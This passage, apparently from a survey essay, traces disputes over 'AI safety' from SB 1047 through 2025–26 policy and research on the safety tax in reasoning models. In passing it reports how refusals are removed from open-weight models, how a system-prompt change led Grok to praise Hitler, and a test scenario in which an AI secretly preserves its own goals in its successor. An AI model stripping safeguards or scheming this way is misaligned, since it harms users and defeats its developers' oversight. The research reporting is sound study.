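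Bender's example was a report commissioned by the US government that warned of an "extinction-level threat". It recommended outlawing the training of models above a set amount of computing power, just beyond what existing models had used. It also said officials should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Bender said that under these proposals people could go to jail for releasing weights, while the harms she cared about continued as before. Ng, who defended open models as good for competition, could have shared her objection to jailing people for releasing weights.

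In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, worried about what happens when reformers adopt the word "safety". He compares AI safety with the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from white mobs through a "right to safety". Because officials defined the problem as lawless violence, he argues, reform turned into modernising the police, and violence by the state became harder to challenge. In the same way, activists who accept "safe AI" as their goal may end up checking audits and risk reports while companies go on collecting data and weakening workers. Chen is arguing by analogy, and audits can also uncover the harms he describes. But his argument explains why someone who wants much stricter control of AI companies might still distrust the word "safety".

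These critics and the accelerationists agreed only that fear of superhuman AI helped large companies. Andreessen wanted everyone to be free to build AI, while Bender and Chen wanted people to be able to challenge how companies build and use it. Andreessen's manifesto lists "tech ethics", roughly Bender's subject, among the names of the enemy. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described two camps that believed AI would decide civilisation's fate, and a third, including many academics, that dismissed both as "AI hype".

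### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 allowed people to test the charges of stagnation and capture in 2024 by comparing what opponents said about the bill with its text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as helping someone make a weapon that kills large numbers of people or carry out a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The bill set no rules about offensive speech, so the charge of censorship hardly applied to it.

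The legislature amended the bill several times, and some objections that were true of an early draft were no longer true of the final one.

| What opponents said | What the final bill provided |
|---|---|
| It would crush start-ups and academic research | It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and versions of these that someone had spent over $10 million retraining |
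| Developers would need a "kill switch" for open models that others had downloaded | Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled |
| Developers could go to prison over a mistaken safety report | An early draft had treated knowingly false statements to the state as perjury, but amendments in August removed this |
| Developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models | They had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

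The bill's threshold was high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, which Meta reported training with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. But training runs were growing quickly, and later models would have passed the limit.

The objection from open-source advocates was still the strongest after the amendments. A developer remained responsible for altered versions of its model unless someone spent more than $10 million on retraining it. People can remove a model's refusals for far less than that, as the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show. A careful company might therefore have stopped publishing the weights of its strongest model, and the public would have lost access to them. Ng objected more generally that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI, because nobody can make a general technology safe against every use, any more than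 a maker of electric motors can ensure that nobody puts one in a bomb. Supporters replied that regulating the use would come too late if someone was already using AI to make a biological weapon.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which weighs against the theory that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by established companies. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. OpenAI's chief executive had earlier asked Congress for licences, but the company now said that regulation of frontier models should be federal and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, backed the bill, and an organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. Anthropic's influence on the amendments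 slightly supports the capture theory, but the changes mostly weakened the bill for every developer, including open-source ones, and the largest companies still lobbied against it. Their opposition does not prove that they would have resisted a federal licensing scheme they had helped to write.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not call the bill a plot by the large companies. The bill's backers had offered the size limit as protection for start-ups, but Newsom treated it as a reason for the veto. A law broad enough to meet his objections would have covered many more developers,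 including some who celebrated the veto.

### Concept creep

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe already thought the word "safety" was hurting them. In March 2024, just after the Gemini affair, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported a fear that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI gives fair loans. He suspected that bias researchers were broadening the term to stop work on extinction risk. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive and frequent critic of content moderation, also wanted the two kept apart, and blamed the confusion on people obsessed with diversity.

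Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed this history. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition of safety, and that the British government had tried to narrow it to the technical risks of future systems.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) disagree with both sides about where the word "safety" started. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. The concept widened "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and "vertically" to milder ones, such as a single unintended slight.

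Fearnley and Habli compare the meaning of "safety" in AI with safety engineers' traditional concern with harm to people, property and the environment. From there, the term has spread horizontally to injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to human extinction, and vertically from serious injury and trauma to loneliness, low mood and overuse of chatbots. By this measure, Yudkowsky's use of "safety" is as much an extension as Nelson's. But they chose their starting point partly because engineers define the word clearly, and a history that began with the small groups discussing extinction a decade earlier would show a different expansion. They also argue from quotations and do not count how often people used each meaning, so their evidence is stronger on how broad the word has become than on how fast it broadened.

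They do not judge whether the expansion was good overall. A broader idea of safety makes developers look for harms that an engineer checking for crashes and burns would miss, such as a chatbot that leaves a vulnerable person worse off without malfunctioning. It also pushes developers to say exactly which harms they mean. British nuclear engineers have long written "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for an AI system could state whether it covers weapons, discrimination or emotional dependence, and who bears the remaining risk.

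Fearnley and Habli weigh this against the feuds within the field and the danger that a word covering every harm will lose its meaning. Researchers who make AI more reliable may not want the public to associate them with predictions of extinction, and those working on extinction risk do not want to be blamed for Gemini's pictures. A vague word also makes it easier to pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli want researchers and governments to keep considering the wider range of harms but to specify which ones they mean. Albergotti had gone further and proposed that different institutions handle the different problems, just as the agency that protects American workers from injury does not also handle discrimination and job losses.

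## 2025 and early 2026: governments turn away from the word "safety"

Within a week of returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI and signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The new order uses the word "safe" only once, when it cites the title of Biden's order. It sets a policy of extending American dominance in AI and calls for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

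The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or cancel whatever obstructed the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. It did not regulate any model, but it meant that the US government was now acting on complaints that investors and online movements had made in 2023.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in 2023. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He thought countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

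Vance made the same three charges as Andreessen's 2023 essay. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quoted him arguing that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* reported his promise that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". A few months earlier, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed California's SB 1047, which made the charge about incumbents look doubtful.

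Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries signed, according to the Associated Press (2025).

Trump's election does not fully explain the change. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that France had begun planning the Paris summit before Trump won. In late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus also cites competition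 with China and growing evidence that AI was profitable.

### Laptops and aeroplanes

Andrew Ng, who had campaigned against SB 1047, welcomed Vance's speech and proposed dropping the term "AI safety". He had argued against the bill on the grounds that harm depends on how people use a general technology. In his letter *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), he applied the same argument to the term, which he thought made as little sense as "laptop safety". He wanted to stamp out harmful applications such as deepfake pornography, and preferred "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build and use those applications.

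Ng accepted that some products are different. An aeroplane, for example, can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot because of how it was built. His argument therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane. Judging by one of his own examples, an unsafe medical diagnosis, it can be either. The fault is in the model if it invents a drug interaction after a careful doctor accurately describes a patient's symptoms, but in how it is used if a fraudster has an accurate model write convincing fake prescriptions.

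Ng also claimed that the 2023 summit had slowed European AI development without making anyone safer. He offered no estimate of what Europe would have built otherwise, and the summit imposed no rules on developers.

### What the renamed institutes do

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

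The American institute followed on 3 June, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though most of the testing he described was for national security.

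| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Testing that continued | Whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks | Whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Work the government ruled out | A focus on bias or freedom of speech | None named |
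| Tasks the government added or emphasised | Research on criminal misuse with the Home Office, including AI-made images of child abuse | Checking rival countries' models for back doors and hostile influence; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Kyle's claim that nothing would change was slightly too strong. Kraus notes that the British institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. So the government, at least officially, moved its work on bias elsewhere.

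The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a more serious worry, that "security" usually implies an attacker, while an AI system that runs a power grid could malfunction disastrously without one. The centre compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Kyle's letter, sent ten days later, partly addresses this. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them.

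The American announcement contains no such assurance. It directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and does not mention the loss of human control. Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The list of tasks supports both views, since it keeps the old testing but adds the defence of American companies against foreign rules.

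Later that June the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never uses the word "safety". The G7 (2025) promised to help small businesses adopt AI, to meet AI's demand for energy and to share its benefits with poorer countries. The leaders worried most about strain on electricity grids and exclusion from the new technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

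The leaders did not withdraw that code. In an annex to the 2025 statement, they promised to publicise the system through which companies report on how they follow it. They also still wanted AI to be "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". Someone who read only the main text might conclude that the G7 had abandoned safety, but companies that had signed up to the code had the same commitments as before.

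Kraus thinks some Republicans avoided the word "safety" because they saw it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship on race and gender. The White House's action plan that July recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a widely used federal guide to managing AI risks. According to Kraus, officials who disliked those subjects could become suspicious of any discussion of AI risk, including the risks of pathogens and cyberattacks.

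### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted him as saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." The order, the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), sets two principles for language models that the government buys.

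The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's first example of what had gone wrong is an unnamed model, plainly Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

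The first principle is about reliability, and the second is mostly about which answers a developer trains a model to give. Neither concerns what a model is able to do. A vendor can meet the second principle's openness requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

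The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the order's two principles but drops its reference to diversity programmes as an example of dogma. Agencies must ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a document describing the model and its tests, instructions for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. If an agency needs more information, it can ask what a model's safety filters block, how the model scored on tests of political bias, and whether the developer changed it to satisfy a foreign government.

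Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these requirements into their buying rules. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Opponents objected that the order itself controlled speech. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report, described the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The EFF, a group that defends civil liberties online, accepted that the government may choose what to buy, but feared that companies seeking valuable contracts would change their models for everyone and abandon work to reduce racial and gender bias. Markey, a Democratic senator, urged AI companies to resist the order on free speech grounds. The R Street Institute supported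 most of the administration's AI plan but was also concerned about government overreach.

Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* concludes that the order is probably constitutional. The Supreme Court has let the government fund family planning services on condition that they do not discuss abortion, because the government may decide what its own programmes cover. But it may not use its money to control what a contractor says elsewhere, so the court struck down a rule that made groups fighting HIV pledge their opposition to prostitution. The legal question is therefore whether a developer could sell the government one version of a model and the public another.

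Lawfare's analysis suggests that compliance is feasible, though not trivial, because a developer can fine-tune a single base model in different ways for different customers. Disclosure makes compliance easier, and some companies already publish their system prompts. According to the analysis, perfect neutrality is impossible because every choice of training data favours some views. It defends a weaker kind of neutrality, in which a model that volunteers firm opinions on disputed issues makes clear that it is doing so.

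How much the order controls speech depends heavily on how officials enforce it. If companies can comply by publishing a system prompt, the public gains information without losing any answers. If officials cancel contracts because they dislike what a chatbot says about climate change, companies will have a strong reason to alter the public version too. A chatbot that had caused a scandal two weeks before Trump signed the order offered an early test.

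### Grok after the instructions changed

Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on X. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Grok then praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, 8 July.

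xAI gave a fuller explanation later that week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. An update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, and these were active for 16 hours. They led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even when those were extremist. According to The Decoder, xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model.

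Musk's comments complicate this account. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to The Decoder. A few days later, Maginative quoted him as saying that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both extremes, and that after he had spent several hours adjusting the system prompt, the underlying model still produced too much "garbage". The line about political incorrectness was probably not the sole cause, since MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the published prompt for the next version, Grok 4.

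A few sentences of instruction made Grok willing to write things it had mostly declined to write before, without changing what it knew, just as removing a system prompt had made Llama 2 refuse less. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reduced refusals in the same period without anything similar happening, so the episode does not show that every such reduction leads to hate speech. xAI had gone further by encouraging a particular attitude. Loosening a model safely requires testing, as restricting one does, and xAI apparently did not test the change well enough to see how Grok would behave among hostile users.

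xAI announced contracts with the US government that same month. Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, later joined other groups in telling OMB that buying Grok violated the "woke AI" order. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, cites its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration nevertheless kept expanding its use, including on a military platform open to more than 3 million people.

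Hickok also criticises the guidance because it lets vendors test their own models and requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. xAI's contract, at 42 cents per agency, runs for 18 months from September 2025. Hickok is a party to the complaint, and nobody outside government can see how its version of Grok behaves. But if the order applies to any model, officials seem to have little reason not to at least investigate Grok.

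### Sacks, Anthropic and the money against state laws

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

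Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said the company had praised much of the administration's action plan and would prefer one federal standard to many state laws. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, because Congress had not set such a standard. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense.

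The exemption is a good reply to the claim about start-ups. It does not fully answer the charge, because a company that already publishes safety plans pays less to comply than a large rival that doesn't publish them. But OpenAI and Google also published such plans, so Anthropic could expect little advantage over its main competitors.

Other companies were spending heavily to stop state laws. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state bill on safety plans for frontier models. Meta also set up political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies on both sides were spending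 money to influence the rules, which weakens any version of the regulatory capture argument that assumes only safety advocates have something to gain.

Congress did not always follow the White House or the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Most Republican leaders, though, had wanted to limit those laws.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

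Anthropic's next dispute with the administration was over military use of its models. Claude was already running on classified networks, and Anthropic supported its use in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. But the company refused to allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

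The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no intention of spying illegally on Americans, and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Amodei replied in February 2026 that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought existing models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

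This dispute was about access. Anthropic wanted to limit what a customer could do with its model, and nobody questioned the model's abilities. The company's objection to autonomous weapons was also about safety in the engineering sense of reliability. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left" and "woke", although its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had nothing to do with offensive speech or diversity. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks, and Altman said it included similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

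The government's position was hard to reconcile with its earlier threats. Officials had threatened to exclude Claude as a danger, but they had also considered using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply it, which implies that the military needed it. Their stronger argument was that elected governments, not companies, should set the rules of war, but that does not explain why the penalty should go beyond cancelling the contract.

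Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for expressing its views in public. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while Anthropic's challenge to it continued. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

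### What the public wanted

Voters did not turn against "safety" as officials did. In spring 2025, a few months after Vance's speech, Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Four in five preferred to keep the rules, and about one in ten preferred speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

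The Pew Research Center had found a similar pattern in 2024. Among the public, 58% worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Of the AI experts Pew surveyed, 56% worried more about too little regulation.

These polls measure opinion at two moments, so they cannot show whether the public was becoming more or less favourable. They also describe the drawbacks of safety in general terms, and someone who accepts slower progress in a survey may still be angry when a chatbot refuses to help with homework. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about protecting their bank details rather than about whether AI should help with biological weapons or write offensive jokes.

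## 2025 and 2026: what safety training costs reasoning models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether safety training makes reasoning models worse. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a rival, R1, in January 2025. Researchers worried that teaching such a model to refuse quickly might also teach it to stop reasoning too soon on ordinary problems.

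### The "safety tax" experiment

In March 2025, Huang, Hu and colleagues reported a large loss of this kind in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen 32B on worked solutions. They trained separate copies of it on two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, from another team, contains long reasoning about why each request is harmful.

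They tested each copy on 1,000 new harmful questions, two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH500) and GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

| Version | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
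| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points. The model then scored worse on these tests than Qwen had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. AIME has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is a difference of three problems. DirectRefusal's loss is far too large and consistent to be chance.

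Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model also lost about 15 points each on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, one of them, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, lost one point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

These figures probably combine lost ability with refusals to attempt problems. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the missing marks came from refusals. Their measure of harm is also strict. One of their example questions is a request for "the f word" in Spanish, which a language student might well make, and their automatic judge marked a correct answer as offensive. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal.

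The training was also much cruder than a commercial developer's. The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight chips and used only harmful requests, so the model got no practice at ordinary problems. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 more harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning. Huang and colleagues say their results may not apply to that method.

### Why refusals might damage reasoning

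The likely cause is that training on short refusals weakens the model's tendency to reason at length. Every DirectRefusal example trains the model to stop after one sentence. The same weights also determine how it starts an algebra problem, and nothing in the training data corrects the model if it starts cutting that reasoning short too. SafeChain keeps the long reasoning and did less damage, which is consistent with this explanation.

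But Huang and colleagues did not test the cause, and their two datasets differ in more than length. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect that examples disturb a model less when they resemble what it would write anyway. SafeChain's text came from a larger version of DeepSeek's R1, and the DeepSeek model was the one that lost only a point.

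### Taking the damage out of the update

Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the loss, and they define it differently. Wang and colleagues' survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that the remedies tried so far still left a small one. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training, so a method could avoid it. The paper proposes teaching the model to reason about safety first, then using reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check. Another approach freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

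The selective method that Sun and colleagues used on Llama, orthogonal gradient projection, removes from each safety update the part that would disturb general skills. It finds that part by comparing gradients, lists of numbers measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. They calculate one gradient from the safety examples and others from a few hundred ordinary examples of helpful and truthful answers. They recalculate the gradients from the ordinary examples every few updates because the directions to protect shift as the model changes.

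With a single direction to protect, the corrected safety gradient is

g′ = g − (g · u)u

where g is the safety gradient, u is the protected direction, scaled to length 1, and g · u measures how far they overlap. Suppose a model had only two weights, with g = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 3, so the method subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). This new step is at right angles to u, so a small move along it should hardly affect the protected skill. Its length is 4 instead of 5, so each update also does a little less for safety.

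Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the other main model in the experiments, gave these scores out of 100:

| Test | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

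On Qwen, projection reduced the average capability loss from 5.1 points to 1.9 without weakening refusals. It restored almost all of the model's lost ability to follow instructions, though exam scores fell slightly further. Llama recovered only 14 of the 24 points it had lost on the instruction-following test.

The method protects only the skills that the developer samples. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpfulness, Qwen's score on short factual questions fell from 3.3 to 1.9, but it was 3.2 when they used only examples of truthfulness. The arithmetic also holds only for small changes to the weights. In one comparison, the method increased training time from less than two hours to almost three. They tested no reasoning models and no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether projection would have prevented the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal.

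### Changing what the model learns first

Developers can also act before post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, investigated whether models learn bad behaviour from articles and stories about AI systems that behave badly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

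They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the system's own. On scenarios resembling the invented documents, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time and the model with the extra documents 9%. On scenarios with no matching documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. The advantage lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the two models chose the bad option 34% and 9% of the time.

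The average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45%. The largest losses, 11 points each, were on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents only in the last 10% or less of pre-training reduced the average loss to two points, although scores for exam knowledge fell by six. Each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to find out how much of the change was due to chance.

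Choosing an option in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well over days of work, which models of this size cannot do anyway. None of the models had reasoning training. Still, this kind of safety concerns loss of control and does not work by refusing users' requests, so its main drawback is that models may become less capable.

Filtering training data removes an ability on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing biology text that could help with weapons. A program searched every document for blocklisted words, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of pre-training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of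 the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated skills such as reading and common sense. A vaccine researcher would still get a model with less knowledge of virology, a drawback the Frontier Model Forum had warned about.

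In return, the safeguard is hard to undo. People can usually strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of text that the filter had removed. However, they could still use dangerous facts pasted into the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood retraining and pasted text together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could use this weakness to give vetted users a version that looks up the missing material in a database.

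These results come from multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to weapons. They do not show whether a filtered model would hinder someone in a laboratory. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, which often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

### Losses that depend on the user's language

An average can hide a loss that falls mostly on certain users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies whose weights had been altered to remove refusals. They gave both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, in English and five other languages, and GPT-5 mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" was the share of comparisons that the altered copy won.

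For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, a Google model, the loss of helpfulness was clearly larger in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. In many cases, speakers of other languages also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Chinese speakers got about as much protection as English speakers but lost more helpfulness in most of the models.

Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness only on the hardest prompts. On the others, the two versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained version's answers were less practical and covered less. A person writing in Vietnamese might therefore get a polite answer without knowing that useful steps were missing. Since the altered copy gave the fuller answer, most of this loss probably comes from reduced willingness to answer fully. But removing refusals can also slightly affect other abilities, so the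 comparison is imperfect.

Yoon and colleagues write that users of other languages "consistently" face a higher cost, but their own figures for Qwen3 contradict this. English had the highest cost in that model family, 57.4%, compared with an average of 47.9% for four other languages, apparently because the safety training barely took effect outside English. To check their method, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data. English again had the highest cost. This supports their way of measuring, but it reproduces the exception, and they did not run a similar check on the main finding.

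### Summaries that change the source

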